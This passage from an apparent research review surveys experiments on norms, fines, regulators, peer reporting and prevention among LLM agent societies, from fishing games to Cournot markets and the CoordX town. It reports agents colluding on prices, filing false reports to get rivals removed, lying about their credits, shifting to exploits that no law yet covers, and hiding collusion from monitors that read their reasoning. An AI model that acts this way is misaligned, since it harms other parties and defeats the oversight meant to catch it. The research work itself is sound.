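Unlike the games above, *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) does not tell agents how their payoffs work. The agents share a lake whose fish grow back between rounds. Each agent decides how hard to fish, eats a fixed amount and dies if it runs out of food. It can also give up some of its payoff to punish another agent, after reading a short summary of what a few others have done. At the end of each round, the agents propose norms in plain language and vote for one, which is then shared with all of them. A run ends when the fish are gone, when the first agent starves, or after 50 rounds.

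Gupta and colleagues first ran their study with simple rule-following programs instead of language models. When they switched off punishment after round 15, the programs' cooperation collapsed faster. They did not report the same test with LLM agents, so the result does not show that punishment sustained the LLM societies.

They did remove two other features from the LLM societies: the vote and the chance to learn from successful agents. Societies with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, and those that could only learn from others lasted 17.6. Societies with only the vote lasted 27.1 rounds, or 38.2 if their agents had started with selfish instructions. Learning from successful agents can backfire, because the most successful fisher in the short run is often the one taking too much.

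Punishment was available in all of these societies, so it was not enough by itself. The vote gave the agents a shared statement of the norm, and this seems to have mattered more than imitation. Similarly, in the Valencia experiment with people, punishment worked better when it came with a message about what to contribute.

### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that the models were trained on text about these games. Anagnou and Salge note that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues begin their prompt by telling the agent that it is "participating in a public goods game". The designs are also very standard. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses four players, 20 tokens and one-to-three punishment, as Herrmann and colleagues did, and *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adapts the same family of experiments by adding managers and elections.

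Recalling a textbook could push an agent either way, though, because textbooks cover both the theory that players should contribute nothing and experiments in which people contribute and punish. Reasoning models may lean towards the theory, and o1-mini's mentions of equilibrium strategies fit that.

Teo found better evidence of recall in the game without punishment. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts. But when the prompt announced the final round, it almost always contributed its usual amount. An agent working through the incentives would have contributed less, because nobody could respond after that round. The model seems to have learned that open-ended games call for cooperation without being able to apply the reasoning behind it. Teo notes that larger models in another study did defect in the last round, so this may be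 a limit of small models.

To disguise the game, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described it as a community project with an "Independent" and an "Accountable" group, but left the rules unchanged. Llama's agents contributed as much as before. Free riding fell from 69% to 46% of o1-mini's decisions, although its agents joined the group with sanctions no more often. The gap between the two models remained large. However, this was a single run, and a model can recognise a game from its structure even without the name. Models also differed in the fishing study, where the agents had no payoff table to recognise.

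Wording matters more than Teo's conclusion suggests. Teo gave the same costly sanction four names (deduction, fee, points and punishment). No name consistently raised or lowered contributions, so Teo attributes the fall in contributions to the sanction's cost and not to its name. But changing only the name moved contributions by up to 4.8 tokens at one model size, while adding punishment moved them by at most 2.3. Contributions were lower with the sanction than without it in 15 of the 16 combinations of name and model size. The exception was at 7 billion parameters, where agents facing a "fee" contributed more than those facing no sanction. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly consistent in this family of models, but its size depends on the name used.

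The choice of model is the best-supported explanation. In the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, models given the same rules and prompts contributed between 5.4 and 18.7 tokens on average. In the fishing study, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time when fish grew back quickly, while the agents' initial attitudes (altruistic, selfish or mixed) accounted for 2%. When fish were scarce, the figures were 6% and 2%, so the environment can also matter.

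It is less clear which property of a model makes the difference. Reasoning was a handicap in the game with two groups, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, outlasted every other model in the fishing study when fish were plentiful. Training probably plays a part. Teo found that models trained to follow instructions opened with higher contributions than their base versions, and no other setting affected the opening contribution as much. An operator can't safely assume that a punishment scheme tested on one model will work on another.

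Punishment may work on people because it hurts. Herrmann and colleagues think that anger at being exploited probably drives the punishment of free riders, and their participants played for real money. An LLM agent loses only points, which exist as a number in its prompt. Anagnou and Salge argue that such agents have only "as-if" stakes, which come from their instructions or their training, and warn that an agent may apologise when sanctioned and then carry on as before.

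*Outraged AI* (2025) had people and LLM agents watch two other players divide money over 60 trials, decide whether to pay to punish unfair divisions, and report their emotions. According to its subtitle, language models "prioritise emotion over cost in fairness enforcement". An agent's report of outrage does not show that it feels anything. But if such reports predict punishment better than the price does, making punishment cheaper may not get agents to enforce a norm when they don't report outrage at violations of it.

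Agents do not appear to need feelings for punishment to deter them. Anagnou and Salge cite a simulation by Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami in which the prompt told agents only that they would die if their energy fell below zero. When a task required crossing a lethal zone, many abandoned it, and with GPT-4o only 33% complied. A described loss was enough to change what they did, even against their instructions, which is all that deterrence requires. However, death carries associations in human writing that a fine of three tokens does not, so the result may not apply to such fines.

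Anagnou and Salge suggest testing whether a sanction works by changing its severity and checking whether the agent's actions change, regardless of what it says about them. The runs with weaker punishment came close to this, but the Llama agents rarely gave the others a reason to punish. A better test would use a model that does violate the norm, warn it about the penalty, and raise the penalty in steps without changing the rest of the prompt. If the violations continue at every level, a larger penalty will not help.

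## Experiments with regulators, fines and reports among language-model agents

In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised the threatened penalty in steps and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They generated 10,000 profiles of imaginary people, with details such as age, income and drug use, and had the model Qwen2.5-72B choose what each person would do when tempted. In one scene, the person sees a Hermès bag they cannot afford and can borrow money, steal the bag or walk away. The prompt gave one of six consequences for stealing, including no legal consequence (level 0), a warning or small fine (level 1), a few months in jail (level 2), one to two years in prison (level 3) and seven years or more (level 5).

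Theft was far more common at level 0 than when the prompt did not mention punishment, and it declined as the penalty rose. At level 3 nobody stole, and simulated assault and prostitution also fell to zero. Real people do not respond this sharply, since theft persists in countries that imprison thieves for a year or two. The profiles also seem to have triggered stereotypes. When the prompt did not mention punishment, 4.4% of the simulated drug users stole the bag, but none of the other simulated people did.

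The prompt asked Qwen2.5 to simulate somebody else's decision, so the model itself faced no penalty. The result shows that Qwen2.5 has learned that prison deters people, but an agent running on the same model could still ignore a fine imposed on the agent itself.

### A market with a public rulebook

In *Institutional AI*, the agents risk losing their own profits. Two firms, each run by an LLM agent, sell the same two products. Every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and each product's price falls as its total supply rises. Economists call this a Cournot market. One firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. The agents can't talk to each other, but they see past prices, quantities and profits.

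Lin and co-workers showed in 2024 that LLM agents in this market tend to divide it, with each firm making almost only the product it can produce more cheaply. In their version, a product's price is $100 minus 50 cents for each unit of it on sale. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, both prices are about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, both prices rise to $70, and each firm earns $1,800 a round, about $356 more.

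To prevent this, the researchers published a rulebook at the start of each run. It is a file that lists every status a firm can have, every permitted change of status, the fine rates and how long each measure lasts. One program, the Oracle, checks the public figures against fixed thresholds, without using a language model. It looks for four signs:

- both firms changing their output sharply in the same direction
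- output that stays nearly equal between the firms for several rounds
- one firm dominating a product
- a firm concentrating on one product

A second program, the Controller, applies the sanctions. It can make only the changes that the rulebook lists, and it records each one in a log that allows additions but no edits. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the rulebook, so an auditor can check which version of the rules led to a fine.

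The sanctions start with a warning that costs nothing. They then rise to fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The last step is suspension, which stops the firm from producing for a fixed number of rounds. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can earn a credit with two rounds of improvement and use it to lower its fine by one step.

The lowest fine would take $630 of the $1,800 from dividing the market. Under the deterrence condition, it would deter a selfish firm if dividing the market led to the fine at least 56% of the time. A 26% chance of being fined is enough at the 75% rate, and a 20% chance is enough at the 100% rate.

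The researchers compared this system with no governance and with a written prohibition. The prohibition, added to each firm's prompt, banned coordinating, dividing markets and restricting output, and warned that the firm's decisions might be monitored, but it carried no sanctions. They ran each version 90 times, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe) by how far the firms specialised and dominated products, relative to the competitive outcome.

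| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six pairings (p = 0.031, the lowest value possible in a test that treats each pairing as one observation). The prohibition had no consistent effect. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini.

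### Why the collusion score fell

The published rulebook did not stop the firms from starting to collude. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, starting around the fifth round on average. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, or nearly five fines per run. The firms seem to have changed course after being sanctioned, which looks more like learning from penalties than deterrence by a known rule. Suspension probably contributed little, because the system refused 244 further requests for it when the evidence had not lasted long enough.

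The score is also closely tied to the enforcement, because the researchers calculated the collusion tier from specialisation and dominance, the same two quantities the Oracle acts on. A firm that spreads its output to avoid a fine therefore lowers its tier, whether or not its customers benefit.

The collusion tier does not always match the effect on prices and profits. Lin and co-workers found that firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. With 85 units of each product on sale, the price is $57.50, and both the price and each firm's profit are lower than under competition, though profit only slightly. This still counts as severe collusion under the scoring rules. If both firms instead gradually cut their output of both products by 18% from the competitive level, prices would rise to $70 and profits by about $137 per firm, but the tier would be 0 because specialisation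 and dominance would not change.

The pooled results include profits but no prices, so they don't show whether buyers gained. Total profit was 16% lower with enforcement than without governance, but the fines may account for part of the difference.

Fining specialisation can even be wasteful, because a firm saves $10 each time it makes a unit of its cheaper product instead of the other. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) warn of this kind of over-deterrence in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, where harsh sanctions make agents avoid legitimate cooperation as well as collusion.

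Another difficulty is that firms under enforcement received advice as well as the threat of a fine. The regulator's notices, sent every round, advised firms under review or penalty to "diversify across commodities". A model trained to follow instructions might do so even if the threat of a fine had no effect on it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) contrasts deterrence with the theory that people obey an authority because they consider it legitimate. Either deterrence or legitimacy could explain why a firm complies with an official notice.

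Advice alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the written prohibition also told firms not to specialise and they mostly continued to do so. But the prohibition never changed, while the notices responded to what each firm had just done. No group received the same notices with the fines set to zero, so the study supports the combination of monitoring, feedback and fines but does not show how much of the effect was due to the fines.

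### Fines that agents have not been told about

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested fines without notices. Two sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds in a market where the competitive price was 1.47 and a single owner of both firms would have charged 1.93. Under one version of the instructions, which told the agents to avoid anything that undermines profitability, they charged an average of 1.73 in the last 50 rounds. The average fell to 1.58 when the prompt warned them that the market was monitored.

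In another treatment, a regulator subtracted

detection probability × accumulated overcharge

from each seller's profit every round. Both factors grow when prices stay above the competitive level. The average price fell to 1.51. Nobody had told the agents about the rule. They saw only their profit after the deduction, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they had noticed a regulator. Fines can apparently work on an agent that doesn't know it is being punished, provided the loss follows its actions closely enough for it to learn which prices pay. With seven runs per treatment and a single model, Garra calls the results exploratory.

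Fines had much less effect in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), which used the same kind of market but had a language model, the "Warden", set the fines. The average price over 20 runs was 1.67 without the Warden and 1.64 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. The Warden's fines were generally a few per cent of profit. Without fines, each firm earned 27.4 a round, compared with 22.3 under competition, so a fine would have had to take about 18% of profit to cancel the gain.

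In Garra's experiment, too, the deductions averaged under 5% of profit by the end, even with the instructions that had produced the highest prices. They were small because prices had fallen, and they would have grown if the sellers had raised prices again. A firm is deterred by the amount it would lose by violating the norm, which can be much larger than the fines it pays.

The effect of a fine depends partly on whether it grows with the harm. Garra's rule is based on a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine does not change the price at which a cartel eventually settles, because the fine is the same for a small overcharge as for a large one. Damages that rise with the overcharge lower that price. The percentage fines in *Institutional AI* fall between the two, since they grow with a firm's profit but do not separate the part that came from collusion. At the 100%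 rate, a firm keeps none of its profit however it competes, so its only financial reason to change is to get the fine lifted.

Warnings had mixed results in the Warden experiment. Telling the agents that their behaviour would be monitored reduced collusion a little. Telling them to avoid collusion raised the average price to 1.90 and lowered their profits, leaving both buyers and sellers worse off. These agents ran on a small seven-billion-parameter model. Similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4, so the written prohibition in the Cournot market might also work better with current models.

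An agent that responds to fines may also look for misconduct that carries no fine. In a second experiment by Wang and colleagues, one LLM agent ran a company, other LLM agents played its three workers, and an LLM legislature passed laws in response to lawsuits. When a new law penalised one way of exploiting the workers, the company switched to another that the law did not yet cover. The workers' welfare score averaged 67.5 with the legislature and 58.8 without any law. Each condition had only six runs and the scores varied widely, so the difference may be due to chance.

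### Agents that report each other

The Oracle could work from public figures on output. Deceptive advertising doesn't show up in such figures, so somebody has to notice it. Ye and Steinhardt relied on the agents for this, letting them report one another in three simulated environments. In the first, marketing agents compete for the votes of 64 simulated social media users. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and users choose the better answer. In the third, agents fish in a shared lake that can run out of fish. Each simulation lasts up to 15 rounds.

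Half of the agents were meant to misbehave. For some simulations, Ye and Steinhardt produced these agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fishing. For others, they used prompts that ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit suggestion to get rivals removed through false reports.

In the simplest design, one report was enough to remove an agent for the rest of the simulation. With the specially trained agents, this design failed in two of the three environments. Among marketers and chatbots, compliant agents were removed almost as fast as violators, because the misaligned agents filed false reports against their competitors. One marketer reported an agent whose post about a speaker "might be taking away potential customers from my product". Nobody had trained or prompted these agents to use reports this way.

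The same agents mostly filed accurate reports when fishing. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by self-interest. A marketer gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not, while a fisher loses most from agents that violate the norm by taking too many fish. Peer reports are therefore more trustworthy when the violation itself harms the reporter. Agents prompted to win at all costs, however, reported almost everyone, and fishing ended within three rounds because so few agents were left.

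### Making false reports less effective

Ye and Steinhardt's first remedy was to check each report. A very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, read the accused agent's actions from the last three rounds, and the system removed the agent only if the model found a clear violation. This improved on the simplest design in 11 of 12 settings (three environments with four kinds of misbehaving agent) and matched it in the other. But an agent whose report failed the check faced no penalty and could file another in the next round.

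The next design removed the reporter when a report failed the check. It was the best of the five designs in five settings, all with agents whose prompts hinted at or spelled out the use of false reports. However, it removed honest agents after one mistake, or after the small model rejected a correct report. With the specially trained chatbots, it performed worse than removing agents at random.

Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score based on its record. If v of its reports have passed the check and f have failed, its reliability is

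(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. When an agent files a report, the system adds the agent's reliability to a suspicion score for the accused. It runs a check once that score reaches 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough. If that report is false, the agent's reliability falls to 2/4, and it then needs support from another agent or a further report of its own to trigger a check.

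An agent can get around this by mixing true and false reports, since two accurate reports make up for one false one. In the last design, each false report costs more than the one before:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

The table applies both formulas to an agent that has filed only false reports and shows how many accurate reports would bring it back to 2/3.

| False reports | Reliability, equal weights | Accurate reports to recover | Reliability, escalating weights | Accurate reports to recover |
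|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

Out of 300 reports, an agent could file 100 false ones under equal weights without falling below 2/3, but only nine under escalating weights.

Ye and Steinhardt scored each design by how well it removed violators while sparing compliant agents; random removal would score 1. The escalating design ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. In eight settings, it also needed less checking than the design that checks every report. It came first in only four settings, so an operator who knew what kind of misbehaviour to expect could often do better with another design.

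Small differences in rank mean little because the scores vary a lot between runs. When Ye and Steinhardt repeated the escalating design with the specially trained marketers, it scored 3.40 over four runs, compared with 2.76 over eight runs in the main experiment. The reliability formula assumes that agents act alone and do not adapt. Agents could still trigger a check by filing false reports together, or by building a good record before telling a single important lie, although the check might then clear the accused.

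Both kinds of reliability score can work without deterring anyone. They reduce a false reporter's influence, but the reporter cannot learn this because the system does not reveal whose reports failed the check. The experiment measured whether the system removed the right agents, not whether the threat of removal made the others behave better.

### Errors, evasion and evidence

Removal works on agents that ignore fines because it does not depend on persuading them to change. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) simulated a society of LLM agents in which one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and kept offending. The agent's profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. A larger fine would probably not have stopped it.

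However, a mistaken removal harms an agent more than a mistaken fine. In the Cournot market, a firm wrongly suspected of collusion first receives a warning without a fine, and can get later fines reduced. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, a compliant agent removed after round 3 loses its rewards for the remaining 12 rounds. Removal therefore needs stronger evidence, but in those simulations the evidence came from a very small model. Ye and Steinhardt suggest temporary suspension or reduced visibility as milder sanctions, but do not test them.

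Removing an agent also works only if it does not return. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can release a slightly changed version of a sanctioned model under a new name. In the reliability scheme, an agent whose score had fallen to 0.17 would then start again at 0.67. Preventing this would require tying the record to the operator.

The Warden study found that regulators could miss collusion if they relied on agents' stated reasoning. It altered the pricing model's internal activity, which raised the firms' profits from almost competitive levels to 78% of the way towards monopoly levels. A language model that read the agents' reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34% throughout. Seven models used as judges did no better.

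Insiders are another source of evidence. Human cartel law offers immunity to the first member that confesses, which saved the manufacturer MAN a fine of about €1.2 billion in the European truck cartel case. Idowu and colleagues propose similar immunity for the first colluding software agent that hands over its records. This could expose an explicit agreement such as the vending machines' price floor, but the Cournot firms never communicated, so they would have had little to confess. Any reward for reporting would also make false reports more profitable, and Ye and Steinhardt's agents filed many false reports even without a reward.

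All of these designs rely on an honest judge. Wang and colleagues tested a dishonest one by giving each ruling or law that favoured the workers a 70% chance of being reversed in the company's favour. The workers' lawsuits fell from an average of 7 per run to 3.7, while the company's rose from 0.8 to 4.3. As with the false reports, the agents the rules were meant to restrain used them against others.

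## Experiments comparing prevention with punishment

The regulators and reporting schemes described so far respond to violations after they happen. *Guardrails Between Agents* compares prevention with punishment more directly, using simulations of the same town, CoordX World, with crimes unpunished, punished and blocked. David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin published the paper in November 2026.

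All three researchers have a stake in the result, because two of them designed the CoordX protocol, which does the blocking, and all three designed the language it uses to express rules. To limit any bias, they registered their hypotheses before each of four studies, reported every run, and published the code and data.

### A town with four crimes

CoordX World copies *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), an earlier simulation by the company Emergence AI that placed ten LLM agents in a town for 15 days with more than 120 tools. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, and the agents could read them in the town's constitution, their instructions and the descriptions of the forbidden tools. But nothing stopped an agent from breaking them, and the police station took reports of crimes without acting on them.

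Akkil and colleagues ran five towns, four with a single model each and one with a mixture. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 town had no crimes. Fortune (2026) reports 183 crimes in the Grok 4.1 Fast town, where all ten agents died within four days. Judging by the logs, they probably died because they ran out of energy, not because of crime. The GPT-5-mini town also died out, although it had very little crime.

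Emergence AI has not published the program that runs its town, so the CoordX researchers rebuilt it from the published prompts, agent profiles and logs. All ten of their agents ran on a later Grok model, which they chose as the hardest case. Each agent acts once per game hour and has 39 tools, including four for committing crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. Punching or intimidating another agent earns Influence, a score that raises the agent's pay for work. The researchers set this reward at the lowest level they tried that produced at least ten crimes a day without enforcement. The amount of crime is therefore partly their choice, and only the differences between conditions are informative.

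The main comparison had four conditions, with five runs of three game days in each:

- no enforcement
- sanctions on witness proof, where a victim or witness could report a crime at the police station, and a valid report succeeded as often as police in New South Wales clear that crime (49% of the time for intimidation, 7% for arson)
- sanctions on recorded proof, where every action left a signed record, so a report of a real crime always succeeded
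- refusal, where the software rejected any use of the four crime tools

The agents' instructions said truthfully which of these applied.

### Most agents offended less, and one offended more

Anchor, the agent mentioned earlier whose profile told it to create conflict, committed most of the crimes.

| | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine | All crimes | Reports | Successful reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
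| No enforcement | 152 | 39 | 191 | 3 | 0 |
| Sanctions on witness proof | 249 | 18 | 267 | 43 | 17 |
| Sanctions on recorded proof | 251 | 9 | 260 | 11 | 11 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refusal stopped every crime, as it should if the software is correct. It also seems to have discouraged attempts, because an agent gains nothing by trying an action it knows will fail. In five runs, the agents tried to use a crime tool only 37 times, and 36 of those attempts were Anchor's.

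Agents committed more crimes under either kind of sanction than with no enforcement, and the researchers conclude that deterrence could not replace prevention. But the increase came entirely from Anchor, the one agent with instructions to seek conflict. The other nine agents committed 54% fewer crimes under witness proof and 77% fewer under recorded proof, so deterrence may have worked on most of the town and failed on Anchor. The evidence is thin either way, because runs under identical rules varied enormously, with total crimes ranging from 2 to 123 under recorded proof.

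The nine agents can't have learned much from being punished, since only 11 reports succeeded under recorded proof. They were probably responding to the instruction that "a reported crime is always proven". That was true, but agents reported only 4% of crimes, because they had to walk to the police station to file a report. Under witness proof they reported 16%, and 6% of crimes led to a sanction, compared with 4% under recorded proof. The agents therefore offended least under recorded proof, where the instructions sounded most threatening but the actual risk was lower. The effect might fade in a longer run if agents noticed how many crimes went unpunished.

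### When agents could report from anywhere

Agents made so few reports that this was a poor test of deterrence. In a follow-up with two-day runs, the researchers let agents report crimes from anywhere, and the agents reported about a third of them. Under witness proof, 21 of 50 reports succeeded, compared with 36 of 39 under recorded proof. The other three reports under recorded proof matched no crime.

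The agents committed 154 crimes under witness proof and 118 under recorded proof, with fewer under recorded proof in four of five pairs of runs. Slightly more than half of the reduction came from Anchor, whose crimes fell from 126 to 107, although the researchers attribute the reduction to the other nine agents, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11.

The follow-up had no runs without enforcement, so it can't show whether either kind of sanction was better than none. Dividing crimes by game days allows a rough comparison with the earlier runs, in which the nine agents together committed 2.6 crimes a day without enforcement. In the follow-up, they committed 2.8 a day under witness proof and 1.1 under recorded proof. Crime among these agents was therefore lower under recorded proof than without enforcement in both studies, while the results for witness proof were mixed.

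In the follow-up study, Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour. The other nine agents received only three sanctions between them, so the study provides almost no evidence of how an agent without Anchor's instructions reacts to punishment.

Even a calculating agent had reason to offend. By the researchers' own estimate, an act of intimidation gained 80 points of Influence, a successful report cost the offender 210, and agents reported about 33% of crimes. The expected losses were:

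- recorded proof: 0.33 × 210 = 69
- witness proof: 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 = 34

Both are below 80, so the penalties did not meet the deterrence condition and crime was still profitable. The shortfall was small with recorded proof, where a penalty of about 242 or a reporting rate of 38% would have been enough. Witness proof would have required a penalty of about 500. The penalties tested were therefore too small, and larger ones might have worked better on agents that weigh gains against losses.

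It is doubtful that these agents did so. Switching off the effects of Influence should have made crime less attractive, but crime fell in only three of six pairs of runs and rose in the other three.

### Retaliation against reporters

Reporting a crime could also be dangerous. After successful reports in the three-day runs, offenders committed 28 crimes against reporters under witness proof and 33 under recorded proof, though 25 of the 33 came from a single run. In the follow-up, the figures were 15 and 17. Some of these crimes would probably have happened anyway, because the offenders had already chosen to attack these victims before they filed reports. Comparing reporters with victims who stayed silent would have helped, but the researchers did not do this.

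If agents do retaliate, reporting is open to second-order free riding too. Keeping the reporter's name secret might help, but it would also protect false reporters like those Ye and Steinhardt observed. Refusal avoids the problem because it does not depend on reports.

### A dishonest enforcer

In all these runs, one honest program checked every action and judged every report. For the fourth study, the researchers divided the ten agents among three organisations, A, B and C, with Anchor in C. They compared two arrangements, both of which blocked crimes and allowed reports.

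In the central arrangement, organisation C hosted the town, blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged all reports. In the shared arrangement, each organisation checked every action for itself, and an action took effect only if both other organisations accepted it. A crime was proven only if every organisation except the accused agent's own found it in the record.

The researchers then programmed organisation C to cheat in half of the runs. It let its own agents' crimes through, deleted them from its log, and filed a false accusation against an agent of A or B every four game hours.

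| | Crimes | Agents' complaints upheld | False accusations upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, honest host | 0 | – | – |
| Central, cheating host | 71 | 0 of 42 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared, all honest | 0 | – | – |
| Shared, C cheats | 0 | – | 0 of 55 |

These outcomes follow from the rules of each arrangement, and the researchers treated them as checks that the software worked. When the host was honest, the central arrangement prevented crime as well as the shared one, so shared checking is worth its extra complexity only if the participants can't trust the host.

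The researchers hypothesised that agents of A and B would respond to the cheating by giving up reporting or striking back, but the agents did neither. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded, and no agent proposed a vote to remove an agent of organisation C. The cheating also hurt C's own agents. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against other members of C. The people who run such a system can't count on its agents to notice a corrupt enforcer and organise against it.

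The shared arrangement has weaknesses that the study did not test and that Organisation C did not try to exploit. Each organisation can veto the others' actions, so a dishonest one could block its rivals' legitimate actions. It could also protect an ally by denying that it had found the ally's crime in the record. Under the rules of the study, two organisations acting together could apparently convict an innocent agent belonging to the third.

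### Seven mechanisms in one market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, by Eugene Ng and Bingquan Shen, compares a wider range of mechanisms in a market of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent can make one of three goods and loses 1 point for each unit it makes. It gains 3 points for each unit it consumes of the other two goods, so it has to barter. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or defect by taking the goods and delivering nothing.

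The market ran for 200 rounds. From round 51, Ng and Shen added three batches of programs that always defect, until these made up 16 of the 34 participants. The table shows how many points honest agents earned on average.

| Mechanism | How it works | First 50 rounds (no added defectors) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out a trade if both sides hand it over | 359 | 1,556 |
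| Network rewiring | Agents cut links to defectors and ask for new partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program issues warnings, fines and suspensions automatically | 318 | 1,288 |
| None | Agents can only talk and remember | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Signed agreements carry a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees a score for each agent | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | A victim pays 1 to file a complaint, and a guilty agent pays 5 | 206 | 852 |
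| Peer punishment | An agent spends points to take away three times as many | 189 | 685 |

Ng and Shen conclude that prevention works better than punishment, and mediation does prevent defection in the trades it handles. It is a mild kind of prevention, since agents choose whether to use it for each trade, pay no fee, and give up nothing by using it if they are honest. They used it for 58% of trades.

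But the regulator also punishes, and honest agents earned 7% more with it than without any mechanism. In the last 50 rounds, when there were the most defectors, honest agents earned 13% more. The regulator's rules, taken from *Institutional AI*, impose fines of 2, 4 and 6 points and then a three-round suspension. Unlike with the court and peer punishment, no agent has to pay to start the process. Those two mechanisms may therefore have done poorly more because of who had to bear the burden of punishing than because of punishment itself.

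The study attributes these poor results to agents leaving punishment to others and being reluctant to pay the court's fee. This can't fully explain them, because a punishment that nobody uses would leave the market as it was without one. Under peer punishment, honest agents earned 43% less than in the market without punishment. They were already 41% behind in the first 50 rounds, before any of the programmed defectors arrived. Perhaps the agents punished one another too often, or used their turns to make accusations instead of trading.

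Ng and Shen ran each mechanism only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. In a later test of mediation, honest agents earned 14% more when LLM agents instructed to sabotage the market replaced the programmed defectors. Ng and Shen suggest that the saboteurs accidentally helped trade, but ordinary variation between runs could also produce a gap of that size.

### When contracts do better than mediators

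Contracts did worse than having no mechanism in that market, but they came first in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six language models in four short social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. On its scale, 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average result | After less successful models die out |
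|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with changing partners | 23–32% | not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which operators gradually switch to whichever model earns most.

A contract in this study is a payment between the players that depends on what they do, such as compensation that a defector owes. Like a sanction, it leaves defection possible but changes the consequences. A mediator, the preventive method, makes the choice for any player who delegates to it. Contracts did slightly better than mediators in these games, mostly because two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate. The gap disappeared once better models had displaced them.

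Contracts were more reliable in *CoopEval* than in the market. In *CoopEval*, payments followed automatically from the players' actions, and players nearly always accepted the contract that won their vote. In the market, agents had to propose, review, sign and carry out each contract separately, and they breached 21% of those that came due. The penalty for a breach was 6, the value of two traded units, so breaching a larger deal could still be profitable. Agents completed 2,717 trades under this system, compared with 12,563 without any mechanism.

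Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation, contracts and sufficiently long repeated play can each sustain full cooperation among rational agents. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all three, so the outcome depends on what the agents expect of one another, and theory does not settle which mechanism is best.

Reputation did badly because the models used it only to punish. They defected against 80 to 100% of partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with newcomers, so an agent had little reason to earn a good record. Adding information about whom a partner had played against slightly reduced cooperation.

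### What prevention costs

Blocking one violation can push agents towards another. In the first CoordX study, some runs allowed a limited number of each crime before the software began to refuse it. In one such run, agents used up their quota of intimidation and switched to punching, which is more serious. When the software blocks all four crimes, agents can still insult or mislead one another with permitted messages. The researchers did not measure whether insults and deception increased.

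Some harms are hard to block because they look like ordinary actions. In *Emergence World*, the town running on Claude had no crimes but more confirmed lies than any other town. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none when the town's ledger showed that it had some. Software can block a theft, but to block these messages, it would have to check every request for help against the ledger before delivering it.

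Sanctions could cover some of these lies, at the risk of false positives. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to search for deception, then checked its findings against the ledger and logs. In the mixed town, they confirmed 12 of 28 suspected lies, rejected 7 and could not check the other 9. Some of the rejected cases were true statements about thefts and arson, so a town that relied on this monitor might have punished agents for reporting crimes.

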